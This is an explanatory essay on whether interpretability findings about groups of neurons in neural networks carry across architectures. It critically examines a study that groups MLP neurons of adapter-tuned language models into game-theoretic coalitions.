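# Do findings about groups of neurons and features hold across neural network architectures?

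## What would it mean for a finding about a group of neurons to hold in another network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its output. Researchers look for parts that do recognisable work and test their guesses by interfering with them. Some findings concern groups of units that together account for behaviour no single unit accounts for alone. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) use "universality" to mean the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar mechanisms. The hypothesis remains open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists several techniques that researchers have adapted to other types of network with varying success, and describes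 separating architecture-specific findings from general ones as work still to do.

A finding about groups can "generalise" in several senses, some of them nearly trivial. Telling these senses apart takes some background on what the units are and how researchers test them.

### Neurons, features and superposition

In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each block of the network adds its output to that vector. Some of these blocks are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which expand the vector into a wider hidden layer and then compress it again. Here, a neuron means one channel of that hidden layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why the term suits these channels but not the coordinates of the residual stream. A nonlinear function acts on each hidden channel separately, which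 makes the channels special directions. The residual stream has no such directions, because one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the model's outputs.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition, but they favour calling a property a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They concede that this is slightly circular. Another drawback for the present question is that the definition assumes large networks dedicate neurons to the same properties.

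Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but this does little harm when features rarely occur together. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so high-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference.

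Superposition is the main reason to study groups of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours and two neurons. If red, green and blue lie at equal angles, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first neuron gives −0.5 for both green and blue, and the second gives 0 for red, as it would for no colour, so both neurons are needed to identify the colour. Each neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, and each feature is spread over several neurons.

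*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses a recent essay in which the interpretability company Goodfire argues that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. The essay's example, however, is a group of 18 neurons. With these removed, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at a probability of 0.91.

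### MLPs, transformer blocks and adapters

A plain MLP multiplies the incoming vector h by a matrix W_up to get the hidden layer, sets every negative entry to zero (the function ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_down:

MLP(h) = W_down · ReLU(W_up · h)

A gated MLP computes two hidden vectors from h and multiplies them entry by entry (⊙) before projecting back:

MLP(h) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h) ), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

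SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the gate controls how much of the up value gets through. For example, if h = (2, 1), two neurons with up weights (1, 1) both have an up value of 3. If the first has gate weights (1, 0), its gate input is 2, SiLU(2) is 1.76, and its activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If the second has gate weights (−2, −1), its gate input is −5, SiLU(−5) is −0.033, and its activation is only −0.10.

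Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several such gates in a language model. The SiLU version had a log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for a plain block of the same size. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. Major model families, including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, have since adopted the design (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). A gated block has three matrices where a plain one has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 channels to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters constant. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ by a third in how many neurons they have.

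A transformer block combines an MLP with attention. Leaving out normalisation steps, the usual arrangement is:

h ← h + Attention(h, other tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. A network without attention has to combine the parts of its input another way, so its neurons may serve a different function.

Researchers often study models after fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a general model to one task. A common way to do this cheaply is the LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product joins it:

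W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

The rank r is the number of columns of B and of rows of A, and α is a fixed scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,000 by 1,000 entries and r = 8, training adjusts 40,000 numbers instead of 4 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, while Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) adapted only the MLPs in *Hedonic Neurons*, whose grouping method is the direct test case for this question.

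Inside a gated MLP, two such changes multiply. Suppose adapters raise the open neuron's gate input from 2 to 3 and its up value from 3 to 4. The gate change alone adds 3.29 to its activation and the up change alone adds 1.76, a total of 5.05, but both together add 6.15. This is a small case of synergy, in which two contributions have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The opposite is redundancy, in which two units have a smaller effect together than that sum because one can substitute for the other.

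### Two tools

Ablation means removing a unit's contribution to see what changes, but something has to go in its place. Researchers have used zero, the unit's average value, its value on another input or, in fine-tuned models, the value it would have had before fine-tuning. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Ablation deletes information that the model needed, and the replacement value can also give later layers false information, which they call "spoofing". To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. On a task where GPT-2-small must complete a sentence with the right name, that constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero and 33.0 per cent as much as the average, for the median component. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came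 from spoofing. Yavuz found that setting twelve selected neurons of Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses superposition by abandoning neurons as the unit. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

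f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b), x ≈ W_dec · f

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries of f, so that most entries are zero on any given input. The list of possible features is much longer than the vector; Wang and colleagues used 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that such features are easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. An SAE needs only activation vectors, so it also works on networks without MLP neurons. However, two training runs on the same activations produce slightly different features.

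### Six claims

Suppose two networks, Alder and Birch, grade hotel reviews from 1 to 10. Alder is a transformer with twelve layers. Birch has six gated MLPs and no attention, and combines neighbouring words through a sliding window. A researcher has divided Alder's neurons into groups, one of which seems to handle negation ("not clean", "never quiet"), and says that the finding carries over to Birch. This could mean any of six claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

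The first claim is that the method runs on the other network. The grouping program accepts Birch's weights and activations and returns a set of groups. This shows very little, because a program that must put every neuron in a group will do so even in a network with random weights. The claim fails if the output is degenerate, such as a single group containing the whole layer, or if Birch lacks something the method needs. For example, Wang and colleagues found hardly any counterpart of MLP neurons in Mamba, a type of language model without attention, whose blocks each do the work of both attention and an MLP.

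Claim 2 is that the method's groups beat baseline groupings in the other network. In Birch, ablating one of the method's groups raises the grading error by 0.8 points, against 0.1 for a random set of the same size and 0.2 for a set of neurons that merely tend to be active together. The claim would be refuted if either baseline did as well as the method's groups on reviews that played no part in forming the groups. Chowdhury and colleagues used both kinds of baseline. Random sets alone are a weak baseline, and Yavuz's twelve capital-city neurons beat them easily.

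The third claim is that the groups in both networks have similar statistics. In Alder, half of the groups are pairs, a few are very large, and two thirds have no successor in the next layer; Birch shows similar proportions. The claim is false if Birch differs from Alder more than versions of Alder trained from different seeds differ from each other. Even if the claim is true, it only describes the groups as a whole, so Birch's pairs might perform functions that Alder's pairs never do. The similarity may also come from the method. A program that only considers small candidate sets will favour small groups in any network, and running it on shuffled activations would reveal this bias.

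Claim 4, that groups with the same function exist in both networks, is the first to compare individual groups. Ablating Alder's negation group makes the network grade "not clean" as if it were "clean" and doesn't affect other reviews. If the claim holds, ablating some group in Birch has the same effect. Refuting it would require showing that Birch grades negated reviews correctly but has no group, up to some stated size, whose removal specifically harms its handling of negation. This is hard to show because a search that finds no such group may have missed one.

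Yavuz's work on two-step questions comes close to a real example. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model must first identify the country as France, then its capital as Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question about the country. The model then began its answer with the intermediate step in 9 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. It never did so when random neurons were used. All three model families therefore contain groups with this effect. But the result supports claim 4 less strongly than the counts suggest, because Yavuz chose the neurons for this effect separately for each question, and the same groups had much weaker effects on other questions.

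Claim 5 is that the groups match one to one. Every group in Alder has a single partner in Birch that is active on the same reviews, and vice versa. The claim would be refuted if Alder's negation group corresponded to two groups in Birch, one for "not" and one for "never", or if the proposed partners agreed no better than partners drawn at random. Finding the best partner for each unit is not enough, because two units in one network can have the same best partner in the other. Wang and colleagues, who matched SAE features this way, point out that the result depends on the direction of the search.

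A deeper problem with claim 5 is that a group may not be unique even within its own network. Yavuz's full group of twelve neurons changed the preferred answer on some questions. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone on 3 of 10 of these questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. If Alder has two interchangeable negation groups, there is no fact about which one is the partner of Birch's group.

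Claim 6 is that the groups carry out the same algorithm. Suppose that Alder scores the adjective and then reverses the score if the adjective follows "not", whereas Birch has memorised a score for each common phrase. Both networks have a negation group, and the two groups are active on the same reviews, so claims 4 and 5 hold, but claim 6 is false. The difference would show up when "not" came before an adjective that it never preceded in training, because only Alder would reverse the grade. It would also show up in an attempt to overwrite the adjective's score, which would change the final grade in Alder but would be impossible in Birch, which has no such intermediate value.

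In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built real networks like those in this story. They hand-coded transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list and check it, two use counting to detect duplicates, and all six are right more than 96 per cent of the time. They generated 100 variants of each solution and measured how interchangeable the internal representations of two solutions were across variants. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, the same test gave 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Good performance on the same task is therefore poor evidence for claim 6.

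Similar representations are also not enough to show that a finding holds in another network. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models layer by layer and reports a similarity of 0.875 before the models' decision forms and 0.274 afterward. Some features the models share do not cause the output.

The six claims are ordered from least to most ambitious, but a higher one does not always entail those below it. Claim 3 can be true while claim 2 is false. Claim 6 can also be true without claim 5, if two networks run the same procedure on parts that are divided differently. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites work in which similar algorithms recur across training checkpoints and model sizes although the specific components vary, and concludes that requiring exact matches of component or architecture is too restrictive. Evidence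 for one claim therefore needs a separate argument before it counts for another.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a problem of generalizing from a sample to a population. A study examines particular models, each with its own architecture, parameters and training data, but the reader wants to know about models outside the sample. Trott proposes five axes along which a component in one model may correspond to a component in another. The paper's examples are attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, but Trott allows for any component, so the axes also apply to groups of neurons.

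| Axis | What the two components share | Nearest of the six claims |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job, wherever they sit | Claim 4 |
| Positional | They sit at the same absolute or relative depth | Extra support for a match under claim 5 |
| Developmental | They emerge at the same point in training | None; independent support for claims 4 to 6 |
| Relational | They connect to other components in the same way | Part of claim 6 |
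| Configurational | They occupy the same region or shape in weight space or activation space | A geometric form of claim 5 |

Trott calls function the minimal standard for saying that two models have the same circuit. Claim 4 is the first on the ladder above to meet that standard, because claims 1 to 3 don't match anything in one network to anything in the other. A study can therefore run its method on a second architecture, beat every baseline and reproduce every histogram without meeting Trott's minimum. The configurational axis is hard to apply across architectures because they have different weights in different places, so "the same region of weight space" has no obvious meaning.

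Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, almost regardless of seed or size. Their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and at 0.95 between sizes. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Trott acknowledges that the study defined the heads by where they attend and did not examine what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore shows agreement on the developmental axis within a single architecture family, but does not test the functional axis.

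In response to the objection that function is all anyone needs, Trott grants that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but holds that agreement on other axes should still raise confidence that two circuits are the same. That seems right for groups of neurons too, where a shared effect under ablation is fairly weak evidence, as the capital-city neurons show. Another objection is that automated tools will soon analyse each new model from scratch, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models agree and differ. Trott leaves open a harder problem with the sample. The models that researchers can study exist because of particular research or commercial interests, and they do not represent the space of possible models. Three language models may agree because their makers copied one another's designs.

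## How were cooperating groups of neurons found in language models with adapters?

A LoRA adapter makes small weight changes across a whole layer, with little obvious structure. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that come to work together under such changes. They scored how pairs of neurons interact, then used an algorithm from game theory to divide each layer into non-overlapping groups, which they call coalitions. They did this in three language models and, in an appendix, in a small image classifier, so the study tests generality as well as the method. In their abstract, they describe the coalitions as "functionally important, interpretable, and predictive across domains".

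### Neurons as players

A hedonic game models how people form groups when each person cares only about who else is in their own group, as students might when choosing flatmates. A division into groups is core stable if no set of players could form a new group that they would all prefer to their current ones. A set that could do this "blocks" the division. For example, Ana and Ben block the arrangement if they live in different flats and would both rather leave to share a flat with each other.

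Chowdhury and colleagues treat each neuron in a layer as a player in a game. They acknowledge that neurons are not rational and justify the idea by analogy with evolution. Training keeps changes that reduce the model's error, and some neurons reduce it only in combination, so those combinations should survive. The analogy is loose, because training adjusts all the weights at once and has no step in which a neuron swaps one group for another. Core stability is best treated as a rule for choosing groups, and the evidence for the groups comes from the effects of removing them.

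In a layer of n neurons, each neuron could belong to 2^(n−1) different groups. That is too many to evaluate, so the method starts by scoring pairs of neurons.

### Two scores for a pair

The cheaper score is orthogonal co-activation, or OCA:

OCA(i, j) = (1 − |cos(W_i, W_j)|) · ρ(a_i, a_j)

Here W_i is neuron i's column of W_down, the direction in which it writes to the residual stream, and ρ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations across inputs. OCA is high when two neurons are active on the same inputs but write in different directions. If the directions are at right angles and the activations correlate at 0.8, the score is 0.8. Duplicate neurons score 0 because the cosine between their directions is 1, even though their activations correlate perfectly.

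Pairwise ablation synergy, or PAS, uses the model's output. Let ℓ be the layer-local score, obtained by applying the final readout directly after the layer:

PAS(i, j) = average over inputs of [ ℓ − ℓ(without i) − ℓ(without j) + ℓ(without i and j) ]

"Without" a neuron means that its weights are reset to their values from before fine-tuning. Suppose ℓ is 10 with both neurons, 8 without i, 7 without j and 5 without both. The effects add up, so PAS is 0. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, an interpretation that a later section examines. They estimate PAS from second derivatives instead of running every ablation, because a layer of 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs.

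PAS selects groups by ablation, so it is not surprising if those groups do well on ablation tests. OCA does not use the model's output, so its groups' results on those tests are more informative.

### From scores to groups

The algorithm needs a way to rank the groups that a neuron could join. The utility of a set S for neuron i depends only on the k members with which i has the highest scores:

u_i(S) = (1/k) · (sum of the k highest scores between i and other members of S)

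Chowdhury and colleagues set k to 3. The algorithm, called PAC Top-Cover, then repeats five steps:

1. Draw many candidate sets of between 2 and 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the candidate set that has the highest utility for it.
3. Draw an arrow from the neuron to its top k partners in that set.
4. Find a set of neurons that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. (In graph theory, this is a sink strongly connected component.) Output it as a coalition.
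5. Remove its members and start again with the remaining neurons.

Take six neurons with the scores below, and let k be 2 to keep the sums short.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | | | | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| E | | | | | 0.4 |

Suppose that the first draw produces {A, B, C}, {A, D}, {C, D, E}, {D, E, F} and {B, F}. For A, the first set has a utility of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, while {A, D} has only 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, so A's arrows go to B and C. The same calculation for every neuron gives:

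| Neuron | Utility of the candidate sets that contain it | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A, B, C} 0.70; {A, D} 0.15 | B, C |
| B | {A, B, C} 0.75; {B, F} 0.10 | A, C |
| C | {A, B, C} 0.65; {C, D, E} 0.15 | A, B |
| D | {C, D, E} 0.35; {D, E, F} 0.30; {A, D} 0.15 | C, E |
| E | {D, E, F} 0.45; {C, D, E} 0.30 | D, F |
| F | {D, E, F} 0.25; {B, F} 0.10 | D, E |

No arrow leaves the set of A, B and C, so it becomes the first coalition. D, E and F can also reach one another, but the arrow from D to C leads out of their set, so they do not qualify yet. The algorithm then removes A, B and C and draws new candidates, say {D, E}, {E, F} and {D, E, F}. {D, E, F} has the highest utility for all three neurons, so it becomes the second coalition. This division is core stable because a blocking set would have to include A, B or C, and each of them already has its two best partners in the layer.

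The result depends on which groups are randomly drawn. If {A, B, C} had not been drawn in the first round, A would have pointed to D, B to F, and C to D and E. The first coalition would then have been {C, D, E, F}, leaving {A, B} as the second. C would have been grouped with F, with which it scores 0, instead of B, with which it scores 0.7.

The result also depends on how utility is defined. In their methods section, Chowdhury and colleagues always divide by k, as above, but in their algorithm listing they divide by the number of partners found, which is smaller than k in very small sets. Under the second rule, D and E each have a utility of 0.5 in {D, E} instead of 0.25, so they form a pair and F is left alone. The pair {A, B} would also block {A, B, C}, because A and B would each have a utility of 0.8 in the pair. Dividing by the number found therefore favours pairs, and the study reports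 many pairs.

Every set of arrows contains at least one group that no arrow leaves, so the algorithm will divide up any layer, regardless of what the scores measure.

### How strong is the stability guarantee?

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Sliwinski and Zick published the algorithm in 2017 and showed that with enough candidate sets the result is very likely to be almost stable. Chowdhury and colleagues set both of its tolerances to 0.1. If the guarantee holds, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than 10 per cent of sets drawn in the same way would block the division. The drawn sets contain at most ten neurons, so the guarantee does not cover larger sets, although many of the coalitions are larger.

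The study probably drew too few sets. In their September 2025 preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote that the number needed per round is proportional to n² · log(n/δ) / ε, where n is the number of neurons and δ and ε are tolerances. For 14,000 neurons and tolerances of 0.1, that is about 23 billion sets, before any constant factor. They drew 800,000 and kept the 80,000 with the highest utility. In the published version, they state only that the required number is polynomial in n. If the 80,000 sets covered the layer evenly, each neuron would share a set with about 210 others, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, and its "top three partners" would be the best of that small sample.

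The paper also describes the sampling in three different ways. In the methods section, sets of a given size are drawn uniformly at random. In the experimental section, only the top tenth by utility are kept. In an appendix, a set's chance of selection rises with its score. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the program actually used.

The coalitions may still be useful, since a grouping can be informative without being stable, but a second run might not find the same ones. Chowdhury and colleagues ran everything with three seeds and report narrow confidence intervals for average scores, but they do not report how often two neurons that share a coalition in one run also share one in another.

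### Models, tasks and baselines

Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned the three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, with rank-8 adapters on the MLPs of layers 7 to 14. They chose these layers because earlier work had located relevance features in layers 5 to 14 of reranking models, and they support the choice with measurements on RankLLaMA-7B. The evidence for using the same layers in all three models therefore comes at least partly from a LLaMA model. Whether such a low adapter rank itself pushes neurons into groups is a separate question.

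Each fine-tuned model reads a search query and a passage and returns one number. There are three tasks:

- **Covered query-term ratio.** The model estimates what fraction of the query's terms occur in the passage. If three of the four words in "cheap flights to Rome" occur, the answer is 0.75.
- **Normalised term frequency.** The model estimates how often the query's terms occur, divided by the passage's length. If "flights" occurs four times and "Rome" twice in a passage of 100 words, the answer is 0.06.
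- **Relevance.** The model scores how well the passage answers the query, so that a search engine can rank passages by the score.

The training data are 500,000 query–passage pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. The test queries come from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, a public evaluation of search systems, and serve as data from outside the training distribution.

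Chowdhury and colleagues compare the OCA and PAS coalitions with three other ways of dividing a layer. One draws groups at random, with the same distribution of sizes as the coalitions. The other two, k-means and hierarchical clustering, group neurons with similar activations. These two methods produce the same number of groups as there are coalitions, but the groups can differ in size from the coalitions.

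### What happens when a group goes back to its old weights?

For each group, Chowdhury and colleagues reset the neurons' weights to their values from before fine-tuning and measured the drop in performance, using the increase in mean squared error for the first two tasks and the decrease in NDCG@10 for relevance. NDCG@10 is a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the ten highest-ranked results are ordered. The table lists the drops for LLaMA, Mistral and Pythia, in that order.

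| Grouping | Query-term ratio | Term frequency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02 |
| K-means | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Hierarchical | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
| OCA | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.10 / 0.09 |
| PAS | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.17 |

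The five methods rank in almost the same order in all nine combinations of model and task. The OCA row is the most persuasive, because ablating those groups does at least twice as much damage as ablating the best baseline's, although the method never used ablation to form them. Ablating random groups of matching sizes does almost no damage, so size alone does not explain the advantage. This is good evidence for the second of the six claims, that the method beats baselines in more than one network.

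The size of the drops is harder to understand. On the relevance task, fine-tuning raised NDCG@10 from 0.18 to about 0.75, a gain of 0.57. Restoring a single PAS coalition in LLaMA lowers the score by 0.14, a quarter of that gain. But each layer contains about 500 coalitions of two or more neurons, and the adapters cover eight layers, so there are roughly 4,000 coalitions. Restoring any one of them could remove a quarter of the gain only if the coalitions depend heavily on one another. The figures may instead cover only a selection of important coalitions. Chowdhury and colleagues do not specify which coalitions they averaged. They also define the drop with the symbol they use for the layer-local score, so it is unclear whether the drop measures damage to the model's final answer or to the readout after one layer.

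Chowdhury and colleagues ran two further tests of what the groups represent. In one, they compared each group's mean activation with a standard list of search-engine features, such as counts of matching words, and took the highest R² (squared correlation). PAS groups scored 0.55 to 0.67 and OCA groups 0.38 to 0.49, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 for the clusters and 0.04 to 0.07 for random groups. Taking the best match from a list inflates R² for every method, but the low scores for random groups show that the inflation is small. A bigger problem is that the list includes the covered query-term ratio and the normalised term frequency, which are the targets of two of the tasks. A group that tracks its own task's target will score well even if it represents no other retrieval feature.

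In the other test, a linear regression predicts the target from the activations of all the groups. Its R² for relevance is 0.47 with PAS groups, 0.38 with OCA groups, 0.21 with either kind of cluster and 0.12 with random groups. The results for the other two tasks follow the same pattern. These figures are averages over the three models, so they can't be used to compare the models.

### Synergy inside the groups

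Chowdhury and colleagues also measured synergy directly. Their pairwise measure is the average interaction between two members of a group, calculated with the same formula as PAS. Their ratio measure divides the sum of those interactions by the sum of the members' separate effects. PAS coalitions have pairwise values of 0.09 to 0.16 and ratios of 0.81 to 0.89, but the method selected them for high interaction, so this result mainly confirms that the selection worked. OCA coalitions have ratios of 0.71 to 0.78, but their pairwise values can be as low as 0.01, which is no better than the 0.02 for random groups in LLaMA on term frequency.

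The paper's headline figures are margins of 0.29 in the pairwise measure and 0.49 in the ratio. The conclusion describes these as gains over the strongest baseline, but an appendix lists the comparison as k-means, which is the weakest. Random groups are the strongest baseline on average, and the mean margins over them across the nine results are 0.13 and 0.38.

For LLaMA on the query-term ratio, k-means clusters also have a negative pairwise value (−0.23) but a positive ratio (0.32), which is odd. Both measures have the same interactions in the numerator, so their signs can differ this way for a single cluster only if its members' separate effects sum to a negative number. That could be true of k-means clusters and false of PAS coalitions, but it would make the ratios hard to compare.

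Chowdhury and colleagues also changed their definition of ablation for these measurements, from setting activations to zero in the preprint to restoring the old weights in the published version. The synergy values are identical in both versions. The two procedures can give very different results, as Li and Janson's comparison of replacement values illustrates, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

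### How large are the coalitions?

Chowdhury and colleagues describe coalition sizes as following a heavy-tailed distribution like that of word frequencies, where a few words are very common and many are rare. A typical layer has about 500 coalitions of two or more neurons, which together cover some 14,000 neurons. One of these coalitions has more than 150 neurons, and about 100 are pairs. Most clusters from the two baseline methods have 20 to 45 members.

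By these numbers, the average coalition has 28 neurons. About one coalition in five is a pair. If the largest coalition has 150 neurons and the pairs contain 200 in total, the remaining 400 or so coalitions average 34 neurons each, well within the range of the clusters. Most neurons in the layer therefore belong to mid-sized coalitions, rather than to one giant group or many tiny specialist ones.

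Besides the limit on the size of sampled sets, two other parts of the method affect this distribution of coalition sizes. One version of the utility favours pairs, and the order of removal matters because fewer partners remain in later rounds. Coalitions can still grow larger than any sampled set, because arrows from different sets join into longer chains. Chowdhury and colleagues report no coalition sizes from a run on shuffled scores, so a similar distribution in another network is weak evidence for the third claim, that the groups have similar statistics.

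### Following coalitions from layer to layer

Chowdhury and colleagues then asked what becomes of a coalition in the next layer. They measured the strength of the connection between coalition C and coalition C′ in the next layer with a quantity they call interaction mass:

M(C, C′) = average over p in C and q in C′ of ( |W_up[q, p]| + |W_gate[q, p]| ) · A_p

The weights are those of the next layer, and q is one of its neurons. In the preprint, p is a neuron of the earlier layer and A_p is its average absolute activation, but this doesn't match the columns of W_up, which correspond to coordinates of the residual stream. The published version makes p a coordinate of the residual stream, which matches the columns but not the sum, because the sum is over C, a set of neurons. Chowdhury and colleagues explain in a footnote that in practice they first add up what each coalition writes to the residual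 stream, but they give no formula for that step.

They next paired the coalitions of adjacent layers one to one to maximise the total mass. For each pair, α is the fraction of the source's output that goes to the target, and β is the fraction of the target's input that comes from the source. A coalition counts as persisting if both are high, splitting if α is low and β is high, merging if α is high and β is low, and vanishing if both are low. The threshold is 0.7 for high values and 0.1 for low values.

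Across the seven transitions between layers 7 and 14, 47 to 78 per cent of coalitions vanish, the most common outcome in nearly every case. Another 17 to 51 per cent split, 1 to 12 per cent persist, and at most 0.5 per cent merge. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the deeper MLPs mainly filter and refine features and rarely combine them. They call the analysis exploratory and point out that a neuron's output stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. A coalition that "vanishes" may therefore have its effect two layers later.

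On a literal reading of the method, nearly all random groups would vanish too. The connection strengths between random groups are all roughly equal, so with 500 groups in the next layer, each would receive about 0.2 per cent of any source's output. Even a group of 150 neurons in a layer of 14,000 would receive only about 1 per cent if shares were proportional to size. Both α and β would be far below the 10 per cent threshold. The one-to-one pairing adds to the vanishing, because if one layer has 500 coalitions and the next has 400, at least 100 have no partner and presumably count as vanished whatever their connections. The results cover only the hedonic coalitions, with no random groups for comparison, so they do not yet show that the high rate of vanishing is a property of these models.

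The procedure may also explain why merges are scarce. Suppose that two coalitions each send 90 per cent of their output to the same target and each supply half of its input. The pairing can match only one of them to that target, and that one does not count as a merge either, because its β of 0.5 is not low. If the same thresholds apply to β, at least ten equal contributors would have to merge before β fell to 0.1.

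Splits, by contrast, seem too common. For a split, one coalition out of about 500 has to supply at least 70 per cent of another's input, and it would be remarkable if a fifth to a half of all coalitions did so. The connections may really be that concentrated, or α and β may be fractions of a smaller total, such as the strongest connections only. Chowdhury and colleagues define α and β in words, and their definition is consistent with either explanation.

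### Do three models amount to three architectures?

LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are closely related and have the same kind of gated MLP, so agreement between them is only slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of one model. Pythia is a more valuable case because it is usually described as having a plain MLP with no gate. Both OCA and PAS can work without a gate, since they need only the neurons' activations, output weights and effect on the score. In all three tasks, the largest drops for PAS coalitions occurred in Pythia. If Pythia does lack a gate, this suggests that the method's advantage over clustering does not depend on gating.

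Chowdhury and colleagues describe the MLP in every transformer block as gated, and their tracking formula includes W_gate, a matrix that Pythia's plain MLP does not have. One could drop that term for Pythia, but they do not discuss the difference or explain what they did.

The tracking results for Pythia have another peculiarity. Every one of its percentages lies within one point of the average of the Mistral and LLaMA percentages for the same task, transition and outcome. A few examples:

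| Task, layers and outcome | Mistral | LLaMA | Average of the two | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-term ratio, 12 to 13, persist | 11.3 | 6.8 | 9.05 | 9.1 |
| Term frequency, 8 to 9, split | 51.2 | 20.3 | 35.75 | 36.2 |
| Term frequency, 8 to 9, vanish | 46.8 | 75.8 | 61.30 | 60.9 |
| Relevance, 7 to 8, vanish | 59.2 | 76.1 | 67.65 | 66.7 |
| Relevance, 9 to 10, vanish | 70.2 | 70.6 | 70.40 | 70.4 |
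| Relevance, 13 to 14, split | 21.7 | 18.9 | 20.30 | 20.3 |

The fourth row has the largest discrepancy in the whole set, 0.95 points. Leaving out merges, which are almost all zero, 41 of the 63 percentages equal the average to within rounding. The match holds even where Mistral and LLaMA are about 30 points apart. The ablation results do not have this pattern, since Pythia's PAS drops are larger than both other models'. Chowdhury and colleagues do not explain the match, and the percentages alone are not enough to determine its cause. Until someone explains it, the tracking results are safer to read as a comparison of two models.

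The two models agree less than the overall ranges suggest. In LLaMA, coalitions persist most often between layers 10 and 11 in all three tasks. In Mistral, persistence between those layers is the lowest or second lowest. Chowdhury and colleagues also report that vanishing increases after layer 12. This is roughly true for LLaMA, but in Mistral the vanishing rate falls between layers 12 and 13 in every task, from 73 to 58 per cent for relevance, and does not fully recover in the next transition. Coalitions therefore change differently with depth even in two closely related models, which counts against the third claim.

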